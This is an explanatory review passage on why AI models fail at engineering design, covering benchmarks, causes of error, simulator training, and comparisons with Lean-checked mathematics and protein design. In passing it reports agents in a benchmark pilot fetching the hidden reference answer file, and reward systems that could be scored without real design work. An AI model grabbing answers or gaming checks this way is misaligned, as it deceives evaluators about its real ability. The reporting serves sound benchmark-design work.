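The tasks, the models and the definition of a pass all changed between 2025 and 2026, so the fall from 34% to 19% does not mean that models got worse at design. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 15% of the tasks in PhysDesignBench but scored 38.6 in EngiWorld. Most of that gap must come from differences between the tests, though the model also ran with different agent software and reasoning settings in each. Models can be safely compared only on the same benchmark, and even then a lead of one or two tasks could be luck.

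A benchmark that requires a design to meet every target resembles engineering practice, where a customer who specifies a maximum deflection of 2 mm can reject a bar that deflects 3 mm, however light it is. Some PhysDesignBench tasks also test a design under as many as 12 combinations of manufacturing variation, which reflects factory production better than testing a single ideal part does.

In other ways the thresholds are unrealistic. The 5% allowance in PhysDesignBench would accept a cantilever that sinks 2.1 mm, while a cautious engineer would aim for perhaps 1.8 mm to leave a margin. The benchmark is also stricter than many customers would be. A chip that misses a target by 6% may be usable, but an agent that reaches 0.142 dB cannot ask whether that is good enough for a circuit with one crossing. All four benchmarks are based only on files and simulations, so a chip that passes may still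 fail when it is manufactured, as Momeni and colleagues acknowledge.

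## Proposed causes of the errors

Researchers have proposed at least five explanations for the errors that models make in design. The explanations overlap, and a single flawed quadcopter design could fit all of them, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | How it could spoil a quadcopter | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Writing in sequence | The model has already chosen the motors when it finds that it needs a heavier battery | Errors fall when the model can revise before answering |
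| Familiar patterns | The model gives a common hobby design although the brief needs an unusual one | Errors rise when a familiar task changes slightly |
| Missing design data | The model has seen few records of aircraft whose motors overheated | Errors fall after training on real designs and their failures |
| Geometry and numbers in text | The model misses that larger propellers would overlap | Errors are worst where shape matters |
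| Too few fast checks | Nothing in training penalised an overheating motor | Errors fall after training against a simulator |

### Writing in sequence

A language model writes from left to right, but the variables in a design affect each other in both directions. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) made an influential early argument that working in sequence leads to errors. They tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about picking numbers from a list. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right, and accuracy fell towards zero as the problems grew. Extra training on about 1.8 million multiplications made GPT-3 nearly perfect at the sizes in its training data, but it still failed at larger ones.

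Their explanation was that mistakes accumulate. In a simplified version of the argument, a model goes wrong at each step with probability ε, and gets back on track after a mistake with probability c. The chance of being right after n steps is then

sₙ = (1 − ε)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁)

If a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each step (ε) and never recovers, it has a 13% chance of being right after 200 steps. Dziri and colleagues treated recovery as rare, because a wrong intermediate result seldom leads to the right answer by luck. But if the model has a 9% chance of recovering at each step after an error (c), its chance of being right levels off at c/(c + ε), or 90%, as the calculation gets longer. The argument that errors accumulate over long calculations therefore depends on whether a model can find and correct its own mistakes.

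*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) reported that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked on tasks such as restacking blocks. When GPT-4 criticised its own answers to a puzzle similar to map colouring, the results got worse because it passed over correct answers. An outside program that checked each plan and returned the errors raised success at block stacking to 82% within 15 rounds. Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that language models can't plan by themselves but are useful for proposing candidate plans to a verifier.

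Results from reasoning models have overturned the first half of that conclusion. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models without tools on 360 new planning tasks. GPT-3.5 solved none of them, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best conventional planning program solved 234. Many of the models' valid plans were long, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729 steps. A model that could not recover from errors would need an error rate of about 0.04% per step to have an even chance of finishing a plan that long.

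Tools have also become less important for these puzzles. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini-3-flash averaged 97% on four sets of planning tasks, with or without planning software. Planning software still helped smaller models, raising GPT-5-mini's score from 77% to 92%.

The results on planning tasks show that writing in sequence is no longer much of an obstacle by itself. But these tasks state every rule and every permitted action, which a design brief does not, so a reasoning model may still miss some of the couplings in a quadcopter.

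Design tasks give more ambiguous evidence. *SciDesignBench* (van Dijk and Vrkic, 2026) tested seven models in 14 fields, from drug dosing to heat exchangers. Claude Opus 4.6 met every target in 24% of tasks when it had to answer at once, and in 76% when it could revise over 20 rounds of simulator results. The sequence explanation predicts this gain, but the gain could also come from the new information the results gave the model about the simulator's equations, or from the extra tries.

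The models also tended to make small adjustments and had trouble abandoning a failing approach. All seven did worse over 20 rounds when they started from an existing design than when they started from nothing. Opus 4.6, for example, succeeded 68% of the time from an existing design and 73% from nothing. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of task had different targets, but the result resembles ChatGPT's fixation on tuning its spring launcher in the hackathon.

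### Familiar patterns

Language models learn by predicting the next word of ordinary text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) therefore expected them to be more accurate when a task or its answer is common, even if the task is a calculation with only one right answer. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when it had to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2.

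Dziri and colleagues found a related sign of memorised answers. In one set of multiplications, 82% of the correct answers came with at least one mistake in the working.

A similar error is possible with the cantilever. If the 500 N load moves from the tip to a point 70% of the way along the 10 × 82 mm bar, the tip sinks by 1.0 mm, but the familiar formula for a load at the tip still gives 1.8 mm. A designer who used that formula would make the bar heavier than necessary.

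Training for reasoning has reduced this tendency but not removed it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview. The model did about equally well on common and rare versions of most tasks, but gaps reappeared when the tasks got harder. It decoded a simple cipher with 92% accuracy when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 47% when it was an unlikely one.

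Corrêa and colleagues tested for the same weakness by replacing every name in their planning tasks with a random string. This makes no difference to a conventional planner.

| Model | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight puzzle types from their structure alone, so it may still have used remembered strategies on those. On the other four, it never identified the puzzle and solved only seven fewer tasks in total, which is good evidence of reasoning that does not depend on familiar words.

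The evidence is thinner for engineering. Textbook habits made up only a small share of the labels given to EngDesign's failures. *NeutronGym* (Ding and Do, 2026), from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, includes a more careful check for memorised designs. Its tasks concern instruments that direct beams of neutrons at a sample to study its structure. In one test, models had to rebuild published instruments from a specification. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5, succeeded in 7 of 16 tasks. It could write only one of the 16 reference designs from memory, and it failed the task for that design, so recall explains none of its successes.

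Access to the answers was a bigger problem than memory. In a pilot, four of seven agent sessions fetched the reference file with ordinary tools, so Ding and Do had to block access to it before the real test.

This explanation is hard to test in design because familiar solutions are often correct. A convincing test would need pairs of briefs that are equally difficult but differ in how common they are, like the two multiplications. Most of the design benchmarks described so far have no such pairs.

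### Missing design data

Published drawings usually leave out designs that failed. *Large Language Models in Mechanical Engineering* (2025), a review of 66 studies by researchers at Queen's University Belfast, gives several reasons why engineering data is scarce. Companies keep designs secret. Much of the reasoning behind a design is not written down, and the rest is scattered across CAD files, maintenance logs and other systems that don't connect.

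If a lack of suitable training data causes the errors, adding such data should reduce them. Some developers make their own. *SimuAgent* (2026) describes a system that turns existing Simulink models into training examples because ready-made ones are scarce. But more examples do not always help. Some small models got worse at design changes after training on EngIntervene's reference answers.

An experiment on steel building frames suggests that the content of the records matters a great deal. In *OraclePhys*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) described frames in words and asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, which storey would deform most under a sideways load. They measured deformation as drift, which is how far a storey's ceiling moves sideways relative to its floor, divided by the storey's height. If the ceilings of three 3 m storeys move 6, 18 and 24 mm, the drifts are 0.002, 0.004 and 0.002, so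 the second storey deforms most.

Li and colleagues trained copies of the model on the same descriptions but with different answers from a finite-element simulation. They used frames with three or four storeys for training and frames with five or six for testing.

| Answer supplied in training | Found the weakest storey | With two worked examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All storeys ranked by drift | 86% | 74% |
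| The weakest storey only | 85% | 75% |
| The highest drift, without its location | 56% | 50% |
| Pass or fail | 15% | 32% |
| Rankings in random order | 24% | 37% |
| No training | 25% | 30% |

The last column is the fairer comparison, because some copies had never practised writing a ranking and the examples showed them how. Training on pass-or-fail answers taught the model something about whether a frame would pass, but apparently nothing about where it was weak. Similarly, a company archive that records only which designs won approval would probably be much less useful for training than one that records which part failed.

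The model trained on rankings also became better at predicting where the weakness would move after someone strengthened a storey. When both models had the worked examples, the trained one found the new weak storey 74% of the time, compared with 16% for the untrained one. Models often missed this kind of side effect in EngIntervene.

The improvement did not carry over to a heat-flow problem with the same mathematical structure. The model trained on frames still wrote its answers in the right format, but its accuracy was no better than chance. If this is typical, engineers would need separate data for each kind of product. Li and colleagues could also generate all their data from a simulator, so they showed that the right data helps, but not that a lack of it causes the errors of larger models.

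### Geometry and numbers in text

A sentence can describe a wheel as being under a car without specifying which way the wheel faces. The Belfast review mentions models that laid a vehicle's wheels flat or put table legs in the wrong place. Weak spatial reasoning was the most common technical challenge it found, appearing in 16 of its 66 studies.

The steel frames are evidence against the idea that text itself is the obstacle. Li and colleagues supplied no drawings, yet their small trained model matched a specialised neural network and did better than Claude Opus 4.8, which scored close to a simple 30-line physics formula. The descriptions evidently contained enough information, but the small model needed training to use it. In FunCADBench, pictures also added little once agents could measure their designs. However, the steel frames were flat and described in one standard template, which is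 far easier than describing a casting with curved walls.

A spatial weakness can't explain the many errors that don't involve shapes, such as the power and battery failures in GPT-5.5's robots. One SciDesignBench task, tuning a controller by choosing three numbers, also involves no shapes, and the best model succeeded in only 8% of single attempts. The best model at designing a molecule to fit a pocket in a protein succeeded in 57%, though the two tasks were not equally hard.

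Poor handling of quantities is a more plausible cause there. Van Dijk and Vrkic point out that models usually predict the direction of an effect correctly, for example that a larger dose raises a drug's concentration in the blood. Meeting a target with a tolerance of 10% also requires predicting the size of the effect. Running the calculations in code should help, as it did with arithmetic.

Models may need to learn basic spatial skills before reinforcement learning can teach them to reason about shapes. In *From Building Blocks to Planning* (2025), a model trained only with reinforcement learning did moderately well on spatial tasks, but failed when it had to keep track of earlier changes itself. Reinforcement learning worked better after the model had learned simple spatial operations.

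### Too few fast checks

*Engineering as Code* (2026) argues that in code, mathematics and chip design, unlike in most engineering, a program can check an answer in less than a second, and developers can use that check for reinforcement learning. The model tries a problem several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

One common method, GRPO, compares each score r with the average μ and spread σ of the group:

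A = (r − μ)/σ

An attempt becomes more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. If every design in the group fails and the score is pass or fail, all the scores equal the average, so the model learns nothing.

Speed matters because training needs a great many attempts. In the two hours that the stent simulation takes, one processor core could run more than 200,000 NeutronGym simulations. Where no suitable check exists, developers may have to use a judge instead. *TOOLCAD* (2026) describes training a CAD agent with a second language model, which had learned from human judgements to assess whether a finished part fulfilled the instructions.

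Training on simulation results reduced errors in several 2026 experiments. All the results below are for Qwen3-8B.

| Design task | Before simulator training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Set the dimensions of a neutron instrument | 11% | 77% |
| Modify a drug molecule | 30% | 41% |
| Choose the dose and timing of a drug | 24% | 36% |
| Adapt a molecule to fit a protein | 42% | 59% |

The first row comes from Ding and Do. Their agent had to match the beam produced by a hidden design, under ranges of conditions not included in its training. A second training run reached 69%, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the improvement is clearly real. Qwen3-32B, which is four times as large as the agent's model, did no better than that smaller model did untrained.

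Partial credit was essential. A design earned 0.25 points for each of three basic checks, such as running without errors. One that passed all three then scored

0.75 + 0.25 × min(r, 2)

where r is the permitted error divided by the design's worst error. With a permitted error of 5%, a design that is 20% off scores 0.81 and one that is 10% off scores 0.88. Both fail, but the model can learn that the second is better. When Ding and Do replaced this with pass or fail, the success rate dropped by 60 percentage points, which is nearly the whole gain.

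The other three rows come from van Dijk and Vrkic, whose model had already trained on worked examples. The gains were smaller, especially when a design had to meet many targets. For drug molecules, success rose from 58% to 72% at the easiest level, which had one target, but only from 6% to 12% at the hardest. For fitting a protein, the model still solved nothing at the hardest level.

These experiments cover a narrow part of design, because the layout of each neutron instrument was already fixed and the model only had to set the dimensions. A conventional optimiser that had the relevant formulas reached 81% with the same number of simulations, and frontier models solved 98–99% without this training. The strongest models therefore did not need practice against this particular simulator, although practice on other checkable problems may have helped them. The results are weak evidence about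 errors in reading a brief or choosing which physics to include.

Higher scores in training also do not guarantee better answers. Li and colleagues trained their frame model further by scoring its attempts. Its training score rose from 0.80 to 0.93, but its accuracy on new frames barely changed. With a higher learning rate, accuracy rose from 66% to 76%, the same as that of a model trained on the simulator's own answers under matching settings. At still higher rates, the accuracy of the version trained on scores fell below its starting level.

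Training on correct answers was possible for the frame task because it involves analysis, and a solver can produce the correct ranking. In synthesis, a simulator can score a proposed instrument but usually can't supply a better one. Ding and Do instead trained their model on its own successful designs, and it got worse all three times.

### When the check is wrong

A fast check can also reward something other than design ability. Ding and Do found nine ways to score in their own system without designing anything. They also rejected four of their draft task designs because a program with no language model could solve them, in some cases by giving a fixed answer or copying numbers from the prompt.

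A model can also reach the right answer to a physics problem through faulty reasoning. *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (2026) gives the example of a block resting on a movable wedge. The block and wedge affect each other's motion, but a model can answer some questions correctly by treating them as one object. Rewarding those answers would teach the model to ignore the interaction, so the researchers removed such questions from the training set.

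A check may also test too little. *Fidelity Regret* (2026) concerns genetic circuits, which make living cells respond to combinations of signals. A program can quickly confirm that a circuit has the right logic, but it gives every valid choice of genes the same score, even though some perform much better in a real cell. Ranking them requires a simulator, and optimising against a simulator with wrong assumptions can select poor designs, as with the cantilever and buckling.

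van Dijk and Vrkic found that simulator training works best when the simulator is fast and reliable, the design has a structured written form, and there are many different goals to practise on. The stent meets the second condition, but its simulation is too slow to meet the first. Cheaper approximations might help, at the risk of training a model to exploit their errors.

### Limits of the model or missing measurements

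The Belfast review concludes that the models themselves, especially their weak spatial reasoning, have replaced a shortage of data as the main bottleneck. Newer models have since made large gains with the same tools, as Claude Fable 5.2 did on BenchCAD. This supports the view that the older models were a bottleneck and suggests that the bottleneck is easing.

The review's own evidence is weaker because it counts how often studies mention a problem, which does not establish what causes the errors. Its search took place in June 2025, and most of the studies that named a model used one from OpenAI's GPT family. The studies most often proposed better data as an improvement, which seems at odds with the conclusion that data is no longer the main problem.

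Wilhelm and colleagues attribute part of the problem to missing facts about the particular machine, which a model cannot work out by reasoning. Suppose a robot's wheels need a torque of 0.06 N·m. The motor has to provide the equivalent of 0.067 N·m at the wheels if the gearbox is 90% efficient, but 0.10 N·m, or 50% more, if it is 60% efficient. When the catalogue does not give the efficiency, someone has to measure it.

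Engineers also face this gap when they work without language models. *Task-Distribution-Aware Counterweight Synthesis and Constrained Co-Design for Serial Manipulators* (2026) describes a conventional method for balancing robot arms. Its calculations passed numerical checks, but friction, play between the gear teeth and drive efficiency remained uncertain. The project's archive had no repeated measurements of motor current or joint torque that could resolve these uncertainties.

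The two positions explain different errors. When GPT-4o got the forces on a beam wrong, the question contained everything it needed, so the error came from the model. When a gearbox's efficiency is unknown, the model lacks information it needs. A test could separate the two causes by giving the same model a design brief with and without the measured values, then repeating this with a stronger model. If the measurements helped both models equally, better reasoning would not be a substitute for them.

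Better reasoning could still help a model recognise which measurement it needs. A good engineer who does not know a gearbox's efficiency asks for it, or chooses a motor that would cope with the worst likely value. The models in VEHBench often started designing from incomplete briefs instead. They could have asked for the missing number without any new measurement if they had recognised that it was missing.

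## Comparison with mathematics, physics and chemistry

In autumn 2026, AI systems settled several famous mathematical problems with proofs that a computer has checked step by step. These results contradict the idea that language models are bad at exact work in general, which their errors in design might suggest.

| Problem | Announced | What the AI proved |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes equations | 8 September | The equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force |
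| Exponential Time Hypothesis | 26 October | The time needed to solve a well-known logic puzzle can grow more slowly than exponentially |
| Matrix multiplication | 24 November | Multiplying two large n × n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 operations, and no method can do substantially better |

### A flow with infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, and engineers use them to design aircraft. For a fluid of constant density, set to 1 here, they are

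∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f and ∇·u = 0

where u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity and f is the outside force. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid. The second equation prevents the fluid from being squeezed into a smaller volume.

Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth. This question is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize (Quanta Magazine). OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a group of about 10,000 AI agents found a flow that does not stay smooth. The flow starts from rest, and its speed grows without limit in a finite time, although its total energy stays finite. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* constructs such a flow for every positive viscosity.

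The flow is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into a thin thread. Its energy can stay finite because the fast region shrinks. If a region shrank to a tenth of its size in every direction while the flow in it became ten times faster, its volume would fall to a thousandth and its energy per unit of volume would rise a hundredfold, so its total energy would fall to a tenth.

Any smooth flow of this kind satisfies the equations for some force f, which we can find by putting the flow into the first equation and solving for f. But when the speed becomes infinite, the force normally does too. The agents had to shape the vortex so that the other terms grew without limit but cancelled precisely, leaving a smooth force.

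This task has much in common with synthesis. The agents had to construct something that met all the conditions in the official problem at once, even though changing the vortex to satisfy one condition affects the others. The result is therefore good evidence against the idea that AI can analyse but not construct.

This result is weaker evidence about what an engineer can expect from a chatbot. The agents used an internal model that OpenAI describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and needed about 88 hours. OpenAI's staff moved agents from other problems and passed useful findings between groups. The agents also built on an approach that Scientific American credits to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

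### How Lean rejects a faulty step

GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and verifying it. Lean's core program is called the kernel. According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in The Lean Language Reference, the kernel accepts a theorem only if its proof follows from the definitions, axioms and other theorems available to it.

An old trick "proof" that 2 = 1 shows how this works:

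1. Let a = b.
2. Multiply both sides by a, so a² = ab.
3. Subtract b² from both sides, so a² − b² = ab − b².
4. Factor both sides, so (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b).
5. Cancel the common factor, so a + b = b.
6. Put a = b = 1, so 2 = 1.

A hurried reader may accept step 5, but Lean rejects it. Lean's rule for cancelling a common factor requires a proof that the factor is not zero, and the author cannot supply one because step 1 makes a − b equal to zero.

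A minimum slenderness attached to Euler's column formula would block its misuse in the same way.

An author can leave a gap in a proof by writing "sorry", which makes Lean accept the step provisionally. A command that lists the axioms behind a theorem reveals such gaps, including those in other theorems the theorem depends on. The Lean Language Reference groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately misleading ones, because both may exploit weaknesses in the system. For high-risk cases it recommends Comparator, a tool that rebuilds the proof in isolation and confirms that it proves the exact theorem statement a person wrote in a trusted file.

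Lean can't determine whether the statement means what the person intended. Suppose an engineer defines a bar's safety margin as the stress limit minus the stress, and asks for a proof that the margin is never negative. If the engineer uses Lean's natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), the proof will succeed for every bar, because subtraction on these numbers stops at zero. A stress of 120 MPa against a limit of 100 MPa gives a margin of 0, so the proof is valid but doesn't show whether the bar is safe.

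Experts therefore read the formal statements as well as running the checks. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, found a small difference between the matrix multiplication paper and its Lean version. The paper states that multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For n = 1,000 that is about 2.8 million, compared with a billion multiplications for the schoolbook method. The Lean version leaves out division. Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that this doesn't affect the exponent in ordinary number systems, but it means that Lean has not checked the exact count in the paper.

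On 5 December, a group called Go Check Yourself reported in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) that it had independently rebuilt the Lean proof. It ran the proof through two checkers written in different programming languages, which guards against a bug in either one.

Testing could not have established the lower limit, because the limit applies to every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. A solver can establish a similar result for robot parts only because its catalogue is finite.

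### Correct proofs with no practical use

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has n switches and a list of rules, each specifying positions for three switches. A rule is satisfied if at least one of its switches is in the specified position. The task is to find a setting of all the switches that satisfies every rule, or show that none exists. Trying every setting takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. Faster methods existed, but under the hypothesis the time would always grow exponentially with n.

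OpenAI's AI found a method that breaks this limit. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another, discovered by one of its internal models, that also has a Lean proof. By late November there was a simpler refutation, which Cook describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

Many practical problems, including some in chip design and scheduling, can be written as 3-SAT, so an engineer might hope that OpenAI's method would lead to faster software. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the method does nothing cleverer than try every assignment when a formula has fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number more than 39,000 digits long. No computer could store a larger formula. Szeider also found that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, though with a weaker bound than OpenAI's paper gives.

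The result completely answers the theoretical question, and faster software was not a goal. If it had been, the method would pass verification but fail validation, like the 3 mm cantilever.

### Proofs without a checker

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. OpenAI therefore published papers on about 9% of the problems it gave the model, and counts about 6% as fully solved.

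This is an extraordinary achievement for problems that mathematicians had left unsolved, but an engineer would notice the low success rate. That rate does little harm if OpenAI could recognise the failures and leave them out. Failures were harder to recognise in the papers without Lean proofs, and only 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof.

OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day of releasing them because a sign error in one also invalidated a construction that the other two used (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). None of the three had a Lean proof. By 10 October, 14 other proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in advanced mathematics.

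The withdrawn papers came from the same internal model as many of the verified proofs. A model that can settle a famous problem can still make a sign error, just as GPT-4o confused tension with compression in a truss. Mathematics has an unusually good method for catching such errors, but somebody has to apply it.

### Theoretical physics

A derivation in physics usually combines exact steps with approximations. A proof checker can't verify an approximation until someone specifies how much error is acceptable and under what conditions. Making these choices is often the hardest part of the work, and a derivation can look sound even when they are wrong.

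| Error | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped term | Using the formula for small swings, 2π√(L/g), for a pendulum that swings 60° to each side | The period is about 7% too short |
| Wrong limit | Setting viscosity to zero to calculate the steady drag on a ball in air | The drag is zero, although a real ball has plenty |
| Inconsistent conventions | Putting a frequency in cycles per second into a formula that needs radians per second | The frequency is too low by a factor of about 6.3 |

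Checking the units would catch none of these errors. Physicists also compare a new formula with a case they already understand, but the pendulum formula would pass that test because it is accurate for small swings. A numerical simulation of a large swing would expose the error. A simulation of the ball would have to include viscosity to do the same.

Benchmarks can grade final answers automatically because the people who set the problems already know the answers. In research nobody knows the answer yet, so a physicist has to review the derivation, repeat the calculation another way or wait for an experiment.

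Formal proofs are starting to appear in physics too, though the meaning of the term is not always clear. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that a version of GPT-5.2 had worked on a research problem for roughly 12 hours, reached a formula and produced a "formal proof" of it. In *OpenAI Result in Theoretical Physics*, a discussion on the Lean community's forum, Huschenbeth (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not explained in its announcement what kind of proof this was, and suspected that it was written in Lean. If so, Lean's kernel had checked every step, whereas a careful derivation on paper would still depend on expert review.

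Even a Lean proof in physics establishes only that a result follows from its assumptions. The Navier–Stokes result, for example, is about the equations and gives engineers no reason to expect infinite speeds in a water pipe. No real fluid can move infinitely fast, and OpenAI interprets the singularity as a point where the equations stop being a good model of the fluid.

On a homework problem, GPT-4 treated a rolling marble as a sliding block, which leads to a consistent calculation about the wrong object. Errors in design are often closer to this kind of physics error than to errors in mathematics.

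### Protein design

In much of chemistry and biology, theory is too incomplete to show whether a molecule will work, so researchers make it and measure it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes laboratory tests of new proteins meant to bind (attach) to particular target molecules. Proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding for all five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, November 2026), which summarises a news report in *Nature*. Specialised models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates, so these results are not due to the language model alone.

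If each design has an independent 11% chance of binding, the chance that at least one of n designs binds is

P = 1 − 0.89ⁿ

which is 90% for 20 designs and 99% for 40. Some targets are probably much harder than others. For a target on which only 1% of designs bind, 40 designs would give just a 33% chance of success.

A laboratory can test many small samples side by side, and it loses little more than the test when a protein fails to bind. Researchers need only a few good candidates to study further. A protein that binds is still far from being a medicine, which must also be safe and work in the body, but the later tests can start from a much shorter list.

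A city that needs a bridge can't build 40 and keep the ones that stand.

### Four differences between the fields

The bridge comparison is slightly unfair, because engineers also reject bad designs on paper. What matters is how many bad designs get past the check. Suppose a share p of the proposed designs is good, and the check accepts every good design but also a share q of the bad ones. The share of accepted designs that are bad is then

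B = (1 − p)q / (p + (1 − p)q)

With p = 11% and q = 2%, B is about 14%, or one in seven. That rate is tolerable for proteins, where it means that one in seven apparent successes fails in a later test, but not for bridges, where it means that one in seven approved designs is faulty.

An engineer can reduce B by improving either the designs or the check. If 90% of the designs were good, B would fall to 0.2%. If the share of good designs stayed at 11% but the check accepted only one bad design in 10,000, B would be below 0.1%. Lean is extremely unlikely to accept a faulty proof, so the model can fail on most problems without adding many false theorems to the record.

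| Field | Is the problem statement complete? | Cost of a check | Reliability of the check | Cost of an undetected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with Lean | Yes, once someone has written it formally | Hours of work to translate a long proof, then computer time | Very high for the proof, lower for the meaning of the statement | Later results that rely on it may fail |
| Theoretical physics | Often, except for which approximations are acceptable | Expert time, a separate calculation or an experiment | Depends on the approximations and the reviewer | Mostly wasted research, unless someone builds on the result |
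| Protein binding | The target is clear, but theory can't fully predict binding | Low for each design when tested in batches | Good for binding, poor for predicting a safe medicine | Usually another round of tests |
| Bridges and aircraft parts | Often not | From seconds for a formula to months for physical tests | Good only for the effects included | Possibly injury or death |

The formula also treats q as fixed, which is a weakness in design because a designer who keeps adjusting a part until it passes will tend to find the gaps in the check. For example, an optimiser will tend to choose bars thin enough to buckle if nobody has included buckling in the check. In mathematics, Comparator guards against a related problem, where a submission passes by changing how Lean interprets the theorem's statement.

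### Cases that do not fit

The table suggests that AI should do well whenever the problem statement is complete and answers can be checked easily and reliably. Frontier models met the targets in NeutronGym, the benchmark for neutron instruments, 98–99% of the time, which fits this pattern. But the best models passed only 19% of the photonics tasks in PhysDesignBench, even though they had detailed specifications and used the evaluator repeatedly.

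Part of the explanation may be how people count success. The benchmark includes every failure, while news about mathematics concentrates on the problems that AI solved. When failures are counted in both fields, the 19% success rate in photonics is higher than the 9% of problems for which a result from OpenAI's model was published in October. However, the problems were not equally difficult, since mathematicians had not solved the open problems, whereas ten of the photonics tasks were based on already published devices.

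The amount of searching also differed. A single photonics agent had two hours, while the thousands of agents on Navier–Stokes had 88 hours and a stronger model. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the October results needed far less computing than the Navier–Stokes work. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts their average at roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's high-end chatbot service. A fair test would give the same model the same amount of computing in both fields, on problems that experts had judged equally hard.

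The harm an undetected error does depends more on the product than on the field. Some engineering work resembles protein design more than bridge building, because engineers can test a design by building it. In the Norwegian hackathon, a failed foam-dart launcher wasted a few hours and some scrap material, so the team following ChatGPT could build 15 prototypes and learn from each. For a small bracket or a plastic clip, a manufacturer can often make several versions and break them on purpose.

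The goal of a mathematical problem can also be ambiguous. The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, two of which allow an outside force. OpenAI assigned different versions to different groups of agents, and the successful group proved that smooth flow can break down under such a force. This solves the official problem, but a mathematician who cares only about unforced flows needs a separate proof.

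A proof can also pass every check and still be hard for people to use. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), Russell Impagliazzo, who helped propose the Exponential Time Hypothesis, called the first version of OpenAI's refutation completely unreadable. He and other experts prepared a clearer version before the release, and OpenAI's team planned a working group to write a proof that people could read in full. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains the faster method for matrix multiplication. Engineers need readable work more immediately, because people will have to inspect, repair and modify a bridge for decades after its design passes the checks.
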